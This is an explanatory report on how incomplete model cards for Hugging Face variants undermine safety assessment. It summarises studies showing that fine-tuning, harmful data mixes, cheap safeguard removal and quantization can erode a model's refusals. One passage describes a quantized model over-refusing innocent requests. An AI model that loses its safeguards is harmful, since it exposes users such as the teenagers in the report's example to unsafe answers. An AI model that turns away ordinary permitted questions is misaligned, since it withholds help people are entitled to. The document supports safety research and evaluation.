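# How incomplete documentation of released AI model variants weakens downstream safety assessment

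## Model hubs, released variants and model cards

A model hub is a public website where anyone can upload and download trained AI models. Hugging Face is the largest. Many of the models there are variants, which are modified versions of models that another person or company released. A developer who wants to build on a variant has usually never met the people who made it, and has to judge mostly from the documentation what harm the model could do in the planned application and how likely that harm is. This judgement is called a safety assessment. Publishers often leave out information it depends on, such as how they tested the model, where it fails, or what data they trained it on.

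Each model on the hub has its own repository, a folder of files with a version history. The weights take up most of the space. They are the numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training and determine what the model does. A configuration file records the architecture, such as the number of layers in the network. Language models also come with tokenizer files, which define how the software splits text into the pieces the model processes. These files are enough to run the model, but a downloader cannot tell from them what data it was trained on or how it will behave. To find out, they can run tests or read the model card, a document that describes the model's training, evaluation, uses and limitations. The card begins with metadata, machine-readable labels for details such as the licence, datasets and base model.

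Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, took a snapshot of Hugging Face and counted 2,942,466 public model records. Uploaders created 1,145,805 of these in 2025 alone. In October 2022 the whole hub had held 74,970 repositories, by the count of Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) in *What's documented in AI?*, so it grew about 39-fold in roughly four years. (It has also become valuable property: Nvidia has agreed to buy the company, as Tech.eu reported in *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026), and expects to close the deal in the first half of 2027.)

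Hardly anyone uses most of these models. Only 97,940 of the records in the snapshot, about 3.3 percent, had more than 100 downloads. An earlier Hugging Face survey, which the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 covered in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), found that 85.6 percent of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads and that 1.5 percent of repositories accounted for 99.2 percent of all downloads. The survey therefore implies that more than 400,000 models had reached 200 downloads, many more than the snapshot shows. The most likely explanation is that Erfan and colleagues used the hub's default download count, which covers only the last 30 days. Either way, the models whose documentation matters to many people number in the tens of thousands, perhaps a hundred thousand.

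### How variants differ from their base models

A base model is a released model from which other people make variants. They have five common ways of doing it.

Fine-tuning continues training the base model on new data, such as a few thousand conversations in the style of a patient tutor. It changes the model's weights but not its architecture. The result, called a fine-tune, is normally a complete model of the same size as the original.

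An adapter achieves a similar result with fewer trained weights. Its maker freezes the base model's weights, trains a small set of extra ones and publishes only those, so a user has to load the base model and the adapter together. In the best-known method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the adapted model replaces a matrix W with W + BA, where the correction BA is the product of two thin matrices. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. For a rank-16 correction, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so together they hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1 percent as many as W.

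Quantization stores a model's weights less precisely. Large models commonly come with 16-bit weights. A typical method splits the weights into small blocks, picks a scale s for each block, and replaces every weight w with the whole number q nearest to w/s, which might take 4 bits. When the model runs, the software uses s × q in place of w, so each weight is off by up to half of s. This shrinks a model with 27 billion parameters (weights) from 54 gigabytes to about 15. People quantize models to fit them on cheaper hardware, not to change their behaviour, but only testing can show whether the behaviour has stayed the same.

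A merge combines the weights of two or more models, usually ones with the same architecture. The simplest method takes a weighted average of each pair of corresponding weights, αw₁ + (1 − α)w₂. Merging involves no training, so a merge's only training data is that of its parent models.

A distilled model learns to imitate the outputs of another model, the teacher, which is usually larger. It can pick up the teacher's behaviour without sharing any of its weights, which makes distillation awkward to record. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* guide lists four relations that a variant can have to its base model (fine-tune, adapter, quantized version and merge), but distillation is not among them. If someone starts from model A and trains it on the outputs of model B, the metadata has an obvious place for A but no dedicated one for B.

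These operations can be applied in sequence. For example, one person fine-tunes a base model, a second merges that fine-tune with another, and a third quantizes the merge. A variant's lineage is the chain of models and modifications that produced it. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) reconstructed such lineages for 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One example is IBM's language model Granite 3.1, which had eighteen direct descendants, five fine-tunes and thirteen quantizations. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, had descendants of their own, but the whole family came to 147 models over five generations. The study could map only the relations that uploaders had documented, so the true families are presumably larger. By the end of November 2026, developers had built more than 170,000 variants on Alibaba's Qwen models, according to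 a later Hugging Face survey that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarised in *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026).

Uploaders often put a model's lineage in its name. In the autumn of 2026, Hugging Face's public listing, *Models*, had 3,192,960 entries. One of the trending models, with 1.73 million downloads, had a long name that starts with "Qwen3.8-27B-TURBO-Fable" and ends with "Uncensored-NEO-CODER-MAX-MTP-GGUF". An experienced reader can identify the base model (a Qwen with 27 billion parameters), a hint that someone has removed its tendency to refuse requests ("Uncensored"), and a file format used mostly for quantized models (GGUF), but would have to guess at much of the rest without the model card.

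### The model card as first proposed

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), a paper written mainly at Google, introduced the model card. It was motivated by cases like commercial face analysis software that made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on other people, a problem discovered only after the products were in use. The paper proposed that every released model come with a one- to two-page record that includes test results for different groups of people as well as an overall average. It suggested nine sections for the card and included a completed example for a small model that detects smiles in photographs.

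| Section | What the publisher puts there | Example: the smile detector |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence, contact | Google and University of Toronto researchers, 2018, version 1; a face-recognition network fine-tuned to classify smiles |
| Intended use | Uses and users the developer had in mind; uses out of scope | Cartoon smiles on photos, descriptions for blind people; unsuitable for detecting emotion |
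| Factors | Groups, equipment and surroundings that could affect performance, and which of them the tests covered | Tests covered age and gender, but not skin type, camera or lighting |
| Metrics | Measures of error and decision thresholds | Four error rates at a threshold of 0.5 |
| Evaluation data | Test datasets, the reasons for choosing them, any preprocessing | The test portion of CelebA, a public set of celebrity photographs |
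| Training data | The same detail if possible, otherwise at least the mix of groups | The training portion of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors | Far more false "smiling" labels for older men |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms and who would bear them, mitigations | The faces belong to public figures |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns, further tests needed | No results by race; gender only as male or not male |

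Mitchell and colleagues' other example, which is more relevant to variants, is a card comparing two versions of a classifier that scores how toxic a comment is. Version 1 performed badly on sentences containing words like "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 performed much better. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that each new release needs an updated card. The same reasoning applies to variants, though their example involved a single team improving its own product, which is much simpler than strangers modifying one another's work.

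*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) says that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it. Because any standard was unlikely to be strict enough soon to prevent misleading cards, the paper also recommends outside audits and adversarial testing. *EvalCards* (2025), which proposes a newer reporting format, points out that the original card predates general-purpose models and has no dedicated structure for safety evaluations. The smile detector used as an example in the 2019 paper can go wrong in only a few ways, and four error rates cover them fairly well. But a chat model will answer questions about medication, explosives or a user's wish to die, and the card's nine sections have no obvious place to report how it handles each of these.

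### The card on Hugging Face

On Hugging Face the card is a text file called README.md, which the hub displays as the model's page. The metadata forms a header at the top of the file, in a simple format for labelled data called YAML. For a quantized model meant for tutoring, it might look like this:

```
language: en
license: apache-2.0
datasets:
- some-person/tutoring-dialogues
base_model: some-person/homework-tutor-27b
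base_model_relation: quantized
```

The hub's software reads these labels, shows the licence, links to the dataset, and lets visitors filter models by base model. Many software libraries add some of the labels automatically at upload. Everything below the header is free text.

Hugging Face offers a template for the text of model cards, explained in its *Annotated Model Card Template*. The template keeps most of what Mitchell and colleagues proposed and adds items such as carbon emissions and sample code. Several parts are marked "optional", including the line that names the model from which the publisher fine-tuned and the societal impact assessment. That assessment is the part closest to a safety evaluation and covers, among other things, whether the publisher tested the model for violent content and whether children can safely use it. The sections on risks and limitations, training data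 and evaluation are not marked optional, but this makes little difference in practice because the whole card is voluntary. Hugging Face's *Building a model card* tells publishers that cards "are not a requirement when publishing models", though it recommends that they fill in as much as they can. About a third of the models that Laufer and colleagues examined had no card at all.

The template is also demanding to complete. It calls for a developer, a project organizer and a "sociotechnic", someone skilled in how technology and society interact over the long term, such as a lawyer or an ethicist. One person may take on more than one role, and a hobbyist who uploads a quantized model alone takes on all three.

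### A developer with a decision to make

Suppose a developer at a small company wants to add a chat tutor to a homework site for 13- to 16-year-olds. The company owns one graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. The developer finds a promising candidate on the hub. A large laboratory released the original chat model with 27 billion parameters, an individual fine-tuned it for tutoring, and a third party, who quantizes popular models in bulk, converted the fine-tune to 4 bits, which makes it small enough to fit on the card.

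The lineage has three publishers, three repositories and up to three model cards, and the developer finds only the last repository at first. Hugging Face advises publishers to consider a separate repository for quantized versions, to link it to the parent model in the metadata, and to document differences in performance. If whoever quantized the model followed this advice, the developer can at least follow the link back to the parent model.

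What readers look for in a card depends on their purpose. When Hugging Face put the question to a handful of people in a small user study, most of the answers were practical: the model's task, its training, the code to run it. Bias and limitations came up too, as did the licence. Erfan and colleagues, who write about the supply chain of AI models, add provenance, version and safety risks. A developer who is about to put a model in front of teenagers needs all of this, and in more detail:

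- Which model is this made from, exactly which version, and what did each person in the chain do to it?
- What was in the tutoring data? Did it include real pupils' conversations, or material that teaches the model to comply with everything?
- Has anyone tested how the model responds to questions about self-harm, sex, drugs or violence, and did they test the laboratory's original, the fine-tune or the 4-bit file?
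- How often does it get schoolwork wrong, in which subjects, and for pupils who write in poor English?
- What failures do the publishers already know about?
- Did any of the three have a use in mind that rules out minors?
- Does the licence allow commercial use, and do the laboratory's own terms still apply two steps down?
- Is the file safe to load? (Attackers have hidden malicious code in model files.)
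- Who will answer an email if something goes wrong?

Some of these questions have the same answer for every model in the lineage, but the answers about behaviour may change from one model to the next. The laboratory may have tested its chat model thoroughly, but only before anyone added the tutoring data or rounded the weights. The developer needs to know whether anyone tested the model again after those changes.

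## What a missing field does to a safety assessment

If no card reports a safety test of the exact file the homework tutor's developer plans to use, the developer must estimate the file's behaviour from the information the cards give about related variants. Each additional blank field leaves less information for that estimate.

### Evaluation results and test conditions

When a fine-tuned model has no reported safety test, the obvious substitute is the laboratory's test of the original chat model. The developer reasons that the original refused nearly all harmful requests and the fine-tuner only added tutoring dialogues, so the tutoring model should refuse such requests too. If that is wrong, the company gives teenagers a model that complies with requests the original would have refused.

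Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested this reasoning in a favourable case, where the new training data contains nothing harmful. They used two small open models, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B-v0.3, and two public collections of everyday instructions with answers, Dolly and Alpaca. The versions they used leave out safety-related questions and contain 14,624 examples each. They trained a LoRA adapter for each model on each collection for five epochs (passes through the data), saved a copy after each epoch, and did this with five random seeds. The seed determines the random parts of training, such as the order of the examples, and few publishers would think to mention it. This produced 100 saved copies, and a follow-up experiment added 50 more.

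They then gave the copies 440 harmful requests from a benchmark called SORRY-Bench, ten in each of 44 categories that range from insults to unqualified medical advice. A separate model, trained on human judgements, decided whether each answer gave substantial help. The harmfulness score is the share of requests that got such help. Fine-tuning raised the score substantially for both models and both collections, and with further epochs the score either kept rising or stayed at its new level.

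The follow-up experiment suggests why. Fraser and colleagues had the Llama model answer the Dolly and Alpaca questions itself, then trained it on its own answers. The procedure was the same, but the model had little new to learn, and its harmfulness score was much lower than after training on the original answers. The content or format of the new data therefore seems to increase harmfulness much more than the fine-tuning process itself. GPT-4o-mini, which customers can fine-tune only through OpenAI's service, was an exception. It became less harmful after similar training, probably because OpenAI adds safeguards during or after the process, which nobody does by default for a variant on a public hub.

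The experiments also show that a score alone on a model card would not be enough. After four epochs on Dolly, the Llama model could score 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed, a difference of about 40 requests out of 440. Two publishers could follow the same recipe and report results nine points apart, and a reader would conclude that one of them had made the safer model. That comparison used a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how random the choice of each word is, and at zero the model always picks the most likely word. At 0.7, even a single saved copy scored differently from one run to the next, and scores generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. When the researchers asked one model twice to write something cruel about Asian students, it rebuked the user once and complied once. A higher temperature raised the Llama models' average harmfulness but had no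 discernible effect on the Mistral models.

Scores also depend on the judge. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared an automatic judge with human labels on replies from a small Qwen model. The judge rated 21.1 percent of the replies harmful, while the human labels put the figure at 38.3 percent, largely because many replies hit a length limit just as they began to comply, and the judge tended not to flag those. If a card reports "21 percent harmful" without naming the judge, the prompts, the temperature and the number of runs, readers can't compare it with any other card, including the parent's.

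### Parent and modification method

A developer who accepts that the laboratory's result does not carry over unchanged might start from the parent's score and deduct something for later changes to the model. This requires knowing which model is the parent. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues, 2025) tested four popular chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 330 harmful prompts. The share of safe responses was 94 percent for Llama 3, 92 percent for Gemma, 84 percent for Qwen and 55 percent for Mistral. If the card does not name the parent, the starting score alone is uncertain by almost 40 percentage points.

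It is harder to say how much to deduct. Taraghi and colleagues fine-tuned the four models on harmless conversations, using four methods that train few or no weights of the model itself, and ended up with 235 usable variants. Safety fell by 2.58 points on average, which was not statistically significant. This result is much milder than that of Fraser and colleagues. The two teams used different releases, training data, test prompts and judges, and Taraghi and colleagues also dropped 19 variants that had lost much of their ability to hold a conversation. It is not clear which of these differences matters most.

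The mild average also hides differences between methods. LoRA and a related adapter method called IA³ tended to preserve safety or improve it slightly. Prompt-tuning and P-tuning tended to reduce it, and P-tuning did so in all eleven categories of harm. These two methods leave the weights unchanged and train an artificial input that the model reads before each request. The base model also mattered. Gemma was the only one whose variants became significantly less safe on average, even though its own score had been nearly the best of the four. Adult content and child abuse content had some of the steepest average drops, although they had been among the base models' safest categories. Someone building a site for teenagers could easily miss this if they saw only an overall score.

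Variants made and uploaded by third parties differ at least as much. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) reports that public fine-tunes of one small Llama model had safety scores ranging from 14 points below the original's to 6 points above it.

Someone who downloads an adapter can often find the fine-tuning method in its files. Taraghi and colleagues checked nearly 50,000 adapter configuration files on Hugging Face and found that 96 percent used LoRA, so the riskier methods are uncommon among adapters there. But if someone merges an adapter into the base model's weights and uploads the result as a complete model, the upload may not include the configuration file. The developer of the homework tutor has a quantized copy of a complete model, and so depends on the model card to identify the method.

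Leaving quantization undocumented can hide a loss of safety, even though quantization is meant only to shrink the model. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 51 combinations of model and storage format across six models. In nine of them, text quality improved or stayed within two points of the original's, while the rate at which the model refused harmful requests fell by at least ten points. In the worst case, a copy of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the quality score rose by 8.5 points while the refusal rate fell by 68. A publisher who tested only text quality would have missed the drop in refusals in all nine cases.

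Seven of the nine came from AWQ and GPTQ, two 4-bit methods that use sample text to decide how to round the weights. Kadadekar tested only eleven copies made with these methods. The common 4-bit format Q4_K_M did far better, with refusal rates moving by less than three points in all six models. Kaya also found no significant shift in either of the two models tested in that format. If the tutor is a Q4_K_M file, the developer has some reason to worry less, but can only know this if the card or the file name gives the format.

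Even the name of the method can mislead. Both researchers tested GPTQ copies of Llama 3.2's three-billion-parameter model. Kadadekar's copy refused harmful requests 21 points less often than the original, but Kaya's complied 5 points less often with jailbreak prompts, which are worded to get around a model's refusals. The prompts and the builds were different, so the results need not contradict each other, but a reader could not tell from "GPTQ" on a card which result to expect.

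Kaya's main experiment offers an explanation. Kaya added the rounding error to the original weights at −1, ½, 1 and 2 times its actual size, where 1 gives the quantized model, and measured how often each resulting model complied with harmful requests. In the three-billion-parameter Llama model, compliance fell by about 7 points for each multiple of the error added. In a Qwen model of similar size, which Kaya tested by supplying the first few words of a compliant reply, it rose by about 5. Reversing the error reversed the direction of the estimated change in both models. Random errors of the same size changed compliance in both directions, with an average near zero. The effect therefore depends on the particular pattern of rounding, which varies with the software and its settings and can't be determined from the number of bits. Kaya tested only three small models, but none of the 8-bit copies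 shifted significantly after correction for multiple tests, so using 8 bits is a sensible precaution where memory allows. The tutor's developer has 24 gigabytes of memory, which is too little for an 8-bit copy of a 27-billion-parameter model.

Some publishers also remove a model's safeguards on purpose. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, write that this can cost as little as a few hundred dollars once the weights are public, and conclude that an evaluation of a base model does not transfer to its derivatives. The results on harmless fine-tuning and ordinary quantization support this conclusion even for publishers with good intentions. The parent's score still gives the developer a baseline, but it does not measure how much the variant has changed since.

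### Training data

When the model card does not describe the training data, a downstream developer cannot tell what the model has learned to do and will probably guess from its advertised purpose. For example, the developer might assume that a tutoring model was trained only on tutoring data and is therefore harmless.

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, show how badly this guess can go. They trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it separately on three harmless tasks. Afterwards they measured the attack success rate, the percentage of harmful prompts that drew an unsafe answer:

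| Fine-tuning data | Attack success, harmless data only | Attack success, one-tenth of the data harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 6.2% | 78.3% |
| Python programming | 46.4% | 86.9% |
| School mathematics problems | 66.0% | 76.7% |

Training on school mathematics weakens a model's safety ten times as much as training on film reviews, which few people would guess. Fraser and colleagues cite earlier work that found something similar: examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats weakened safety most. The training data for a good homework tutor contains many examples of all three.

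The right-hand column shows a different danger. The film-review model was the safest of the three when fine-tuned on clean data, but about as bad as the mathematics model when some harmful examples were mixed in. A card that reads "fine-tuned for sentiment analysis" would fit both versions.

These figures probably overstate the risk for a major laboratory's chat model, because Alssum and colleagues did their model's safety training themselves, with only 10,000 examples. But Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, saw a similar collapse in Qwen3-8B, which comes with its developer's own safety training. They fine-tuned it on 5,000 Dolly examples and used a rating model to score the safety of its answers as training went on. The score fell from about 5 to 4 while the weights were changing fastest, then dropped below 1 even though the changes had slowed.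 Someone who stopped training early could have published a fairly safe model made from the same dataset. The model card should therefore give the amount of training as well as the dataset's name.

Anything the publisher did to protect safety also matters. In another run with the mathematics problems, Alssum and colleagues kept reintroducing 250 safety examples along with the model's original responses to them. The attack success rate was 0.5 percent instead of 66 percent, and the model solved nearly as many problems. If a publisher does this but doesn't document it, the much safer model looks the same as the others on paper.

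A complete description of the data would help an assessor but would not settle whether a variant is safe, since people cannot reliably spot which harmless examples weaken a model's safety. Wang and colleagues found that examples contribute very unequally to this effect, and that the risky ones can pass filters for toxic content. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites earlier research in which misbehaviour spread beyond the narrow task a model was trained on, and in which a model picked up traits from data with no apparent connection to them. Still, the dataset gives an assessor more to go on than the model's name, which is all they have without it. They can search the data for harmful material, apply a scoring method like the one Wang and colleagues propose, or notice that it consists of mathematics and decide to test this variant before the others.

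### Version

A test result is useful only if it concerns the file that the developer downloads. Publishers can replace the weights in a repository without updating the card, which then describes a model that is no longer there. A repository may also hold several copies quantized to different levels of precision under one card. In Kadadekar's tests, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters kept its quality when stored at roughly 2 bits, but its refusal rate fell by 12 points, so a result for an 8-bit copy would have been a poor guide to the 2-bit one.

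The parent's version matters for the same reason. Suppose the laboratory finds that its chat model gives dangerous dieting advice and releases a corrected version in May. A fine-tune uploaded in June could be based on either version. If the metadata gives only the model family's name, the developer may read about the correction and wrongly assume that it applies to the tutor.

Models whose names differ by one word can differ greatly in safety training. Meta publishes Llama-3.2-1B both as a plain model, which continues text, and as an "Instruct" model, which is further trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. Fraser and colleagues describe both of their base models as instruction-tuned, but link to the repositories of the plain releases. If those are the files they used, the models had less safety training to lose than a typical chat model, so the size of the loss may not carry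 over to chat models. Readers can notice this mismatch by following the paper's links, but they can't make the same check when a model card gives no version or link.

### Limitations and intended use

Some of the most useful information on a model card requires no testing. Mistral AI states on the card for its 7-billion-parameter Instruct model that it "does not have any moderation mechanism". A developer who reads that is better prepared for the 55 percent safety score that Taraghi and colleagues measured. If someone fine-tunes the model and leaves the statement out of the new card, the next developer sees a fluent, polite assistant and has no particular reason to suspect a problem.

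The typical error is to assume that a failure doesn't exist because the documentation doesn't list it. Someone who fine-tuned a tutoring model and has used it every day for a month may know that it accepts wrong answers from pupils who insist, or that it turns flirtatious in long conversations. They could write this down in two minutes, but an outsider testing the model with a standard set of harmful prompts might never find it.

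A model's limitations can also include too much caution. Kaya's 4-bit Llama model complied with fewer jailbreak prompts than the original, but its refusal rate for innocent requests phrased in a similar style was also 5.7 points higher. The first result alone looks like an improvement. An AI tutor with this fault might turn away a pupil who asks an awkwardly worded question about the chemistry of explosives for a history essay.

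A developer can learn from a statement of intended use which risks the publisher had in mind. The fine-tuner may have built the tutor for adults returning to education and tested it thoroughly with them. The results could all be accurate and still be weak evidence of the tutor's safety on a site for 13-year-olds, because an answer about sex or dieting that is acceptable for an adult may be bad for a child. If the card omits the intended use, the developer will tend to assume the tests covered a use like their own.

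### What an assessor can infer from silence

A blank field is also a fact about the publisher, and the developer may wonder whether to hold it against the model. When a card reports no safety test, the developer can't tell from the card which of the usual explanations applies: nobody tested the model, somebody tested it and it did badly, or it did well and nobody wrote up the result.

Economists have an argument for assuming the worst when information is withheld. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of closed boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and may keep quiet but may not lie. If a box has no label, a rational buyer concludes that it is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have written "at least three" and charged more. If the label reads "at least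 six", the box contains exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. Every seller with any apples therefore does best by revealing the true number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, likewise concluded from a model of a salesman that buyers expect any information he withholds to be unfavourable.

By this argument, the publishers on a model hub with the best safety results would post them. Readers would then think less of the remaining models, so the publishers with the best results among those would gain by posting too, and so on until only the worst models had blank cards. If this happened, nobody would need to require disclosure, because a blank card would be as informative as a bad score.

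Grossman's argument depends on assumptions he states, and most of them do not hold on a hub. The seller must know the quality of the goods, and buyers must know that the seller knows. Someone who quantizes models in bulk and never tests them has no result to hide. Disclosure must also cost almost nothing. Counting apples is easy, but a safety test takes computing time, a judge and, given the variation that Fraser and colleagues found, several runs. Grossman mentions a doctor who cannot convey the value of his research on ulcers without first teaching the patient medicine. A hobbyist trying to explain an evaluation to a busy developer faces nearly the same difficulty.

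The apple seller also gets paid more for a fuller box, but most model variants are free, and a person who uploaded one for their own convenience gains little if strangers think it safe. Claims must also be easy to check after the sale so that the seller can guarantee them, whereas common open licences such as Apache 2.0 disclaim all warranties. Finally, buyers must read the card, notice the blank and draw the right conclusion from it.

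Whether a missing field is a bad sign therefore depends on who tends to leave it blank. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of unannounced changes to AI companies' safety frameworks, distinguishes inattentive omissions from one-sided ones. Inattention leaves uneven gaps that do not favour one side, so it cannot fully explain omissions that consistently do.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a hub has 1,000 variants, 700 sound and 300 with degraded safety. In one scenario, publishers report a safety test for 10 percent of the sound variants and 2 percent of the degraded ones. In the other, they report one for 90 percent of the sound variants and 20 percent of the degraded ones.

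| | Reporting is rare | Reporting is normal |
|---|---|---|
| Sound variants with a reported test | 70 | 630 |
| Sound variants without one | 630 | 70 |
| Degraded variants with a reported test | 6 | 60 |
| Degraded variants without one | 294 | 240 |
| Chance of degradation if no test is reported | 294 ÷ 924 = 31.8% | 240 ÷ 310 = 77.4% |
| Chance of degradation if a test is reported | 6 ÷ 76 = 7.9% | 60 ÷ 690 = 8.7% |

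Before looking at the card, the developer would put the chance of degradation at 30 percent. A blank raises this to only 31.8 percent if reporting is rare, which is hardly worth noticing, but to 77.4 percent if reporting is normal, in which case the developer should probably look for another model. In general, a blank multiplies the odds of degradation by (1 − d)/(1 − s), where d and s are the shares of degraded and sound variants with a reported test. That factor is 0.98/0.90, or about 1.1, in the first scenario and 0.80/0.10, or 8, in the second. Grossman's apple boxes correspond to the extreme case where s equals 1, so a blank proves degradation.

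In the last row of the table, a reported test is about equally reassuring in both scenarios, even before the developer reads the result. Wider reporting mainly changes what a blank means, so each publisher who starts to report good results makes the remaining blanks slightly more suspicious. Public hubs are much closer to the first scenario, since most cards have no evaluation results.

Both scenarios can also occur on the same hub, because publishers have different habits. If the laboratory behind the original chat model published safety results for its last five releases but none for this one, the developer has good reason to worry. But if the third party who made the 4-bit file has uploaded thousands of models without ever reporting a test, the missing result is almost no evidence about this one, and the developer is left with the starting estimate. That estimate was 30 percent in the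 example, but developers aren't given one for real variants.

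## Which fields get filled in

The large studies of Hugging Face can't supply that estimate, because they examined documentation and did not test the models. They do show how often publishers fill in each part of a card, which determines how suspicious a reader should be of a blank. The usual measure is the fill rate, the share of models, or of model cards, in which a field has any content. Depending on the study, between 10 and 75 percent of models come with some information about safety. Much of that gap comes from differences in what the researchers counted and how.

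### Early counts

Liang and colleagues found that 32,111 of the hub's 74,970 repositories, or 42.8 percent, had a model card on 1 October 2022. There were too many cards to read by hand, so the researchers used a program to search them for keywords associated with each section. A mention of CO2, for instance, counted as an environmental impact section. By this measure, 74.3 percent of the cards covered training, 17.4 percent limitations, 15.4 percent evaluation and 2.0 percent environmental impact. The rate for training was still rising, while the rates for limitations and evaluation were falling.

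Many of these sections lacked the information an assessor would want most. Liang and colleagues also used a topic model, a program that groups sentences with similar content, to see what publishers wrote about. They found test results in only 26.9 percent of the evaluation sections, which is about 4 percent of all cards. The typical result was an accuracy score averaged over a whole test set, so even those cards might contain nothing about harmful requests. Among the training sections, 39.5 percent gave settings such as the number of epochs and 32.7 percent described the data. So although 74.3 percent of all cards had a training section, only about 24 percent described the training data.

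*The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar figure, based on reading the cards. In July 2022, 21,902 of the hub's 55,280 models had a card with any text in it, and two of the researchers read a random sample of 378 of those cards. Of the sampled cards, 57.7 percent had a heading for training data, but 30.2 percent had the heading with nothing under it, so only about 28 percent had any text there. For intended use, 52.4 percent had the heading and 31 percent left it empty, so only about 21 percent had text. A likely cause of the empty headings is software that creates a card with standard headings and leaves the publisher to complete them. Ethical considerations and caveats and recommendations each had a heading in just one of the 378 cards.

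When a model card names a dataset, a developer can sometimes learn more from the dataset's own card on Hugging Face. In *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, Yang, Liang and Zou (2024) counted 24,065 datasets there in March 2023. Only 7,433 of them, or 30.9 percent, had a card with any content, and another 6,578 had an empty card file. Even in the cards of the 100 most popular datasets, the section on social impact, biases and limitations made up only 2.1 percent of the text. If the homework tutor's card names a collection of tutoring dialogues, that dataset's page may well have no documentation.

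### More recent samples

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *RiskRAG*, downloaded the hub's model cards in July 2024, when 461,181 of its 765,973 repositories had one. They used search patterns to find sections on risks, limitations, bias, ethical considerations, misuse, out-of-scope uses, and responsibility and safety. This broad search found such sections in only 64,116 cards, or 14 percent.

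After Rao and colleagues removed exact duplicates, 2,672 cards with a risk section remained, so 96 percent of the cards with one had repeated another card's section word for word. Probably even fewer than 2,672 sections were written for the model they describe, because a copy with one altered word counts as a new text.

Copying the original model's documentation is sometimes reasonable. If the original chat model learned from biased web pages, every variant of it in effect did too, so the publisher of a quantized copy may as well repeat the warning. But a copied claim that the model reliably refuses harmful requests may no longer be true of the variant. Copying also makes warnings look better supported than they are. If a developer compares five tutoring models and finds the same paragraph about risks in all five, that paragraph is still only one publisher's opinion.

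The most encouraging figure is for the most popular models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on 11 January 2026. Of these 500, 498 had a model card and 376 (75.2 percent) had what the researchers call safety-specific fields.

Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, report similarly high rates for 100 cards. They graded eleven kinds of information in each card as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. More than 90 percent of the cards at least mentioned evaluation metrics, about 65 percent mentioned safety evaluation, and about 60 percent mentioned bias and fairness. They do not explain how they picked the cards. Since Liang and colleagues found evaluation sections in only 15.4 percent of cards, the sample probably leans heavily towards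 well-known models.

The largest recent study of models that people use is by Erfan and colleagues, who analysed the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. They used a free program, rather than searching the cards themselves, to compile the information it could find about each model into an AI bill of materials (AIBOM), a machine-readable inventory of a model's components, data, licences and documented risks. They then counted which fields had content. Licences appeared in 73.14 percent of the inventories, datasets in 39.35 percent, training settings in 25.40 percent, technical limitations in 16.74 percent and a safety-risk assessment in 9.76 percent.

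| Study | Data from | Sample | Method | Main fill rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lang Oreamuno and colleagues | July 2022 | 378 of 21,902 model cards | Reading | Text on training data about 28%, on intended use about 21% |
| Liang and colleagues | October 2022 | 32,111 model cards | Keyword search | Training 74.3%, limitations 17.4%, evaluation 15.4% |
| Yang and colleagues | March 2023 | 24,065 datasets | Matching of section titles | Dataset card with any content 30.9% |
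| Rao and colleagues | July 2024 | 461,181 model cards | Search patterns for risk sections | Risks 14%, of which 96% copied |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 2025 | 100 model cards | Grading on three levels | Evaluation metrics over 90%, safety evaluation about 65% |
| Chae and colleagues | January 2026 | 500 most downloaded models | Keyword search | Safety 75.2% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 2026 | 97,940 models with over 100 downloads | Automatic extraction into fields | Datasets 39.35%, limitations 16.74%, safety-risk assessment 9.76% |

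### Shares of cards and shares of models

The 17.4 percent limitations rate from 2022 covers only repositories with a card, and more than half had none. About 5,590 cards had a limitations section, which is 7.5 percent of all 74,970 repositories. Measured against all repositories, the rate also falls from 15.4 to 6.6 percent for evaluation sections and from 74.3 to 31.8 percent for training sections.

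The choice of denominator can reverse a trend. The share of cards with text about limitations or risks fell from 17.4 percent in 2022 to 14 percent in 2024. The share of repositories with such text rose from 7.5 to 8.4 percent over the same period, because more repositories had a card (60 percent by 2024). These figures come from two studies that used different search terms, which limits how well they can be compared.

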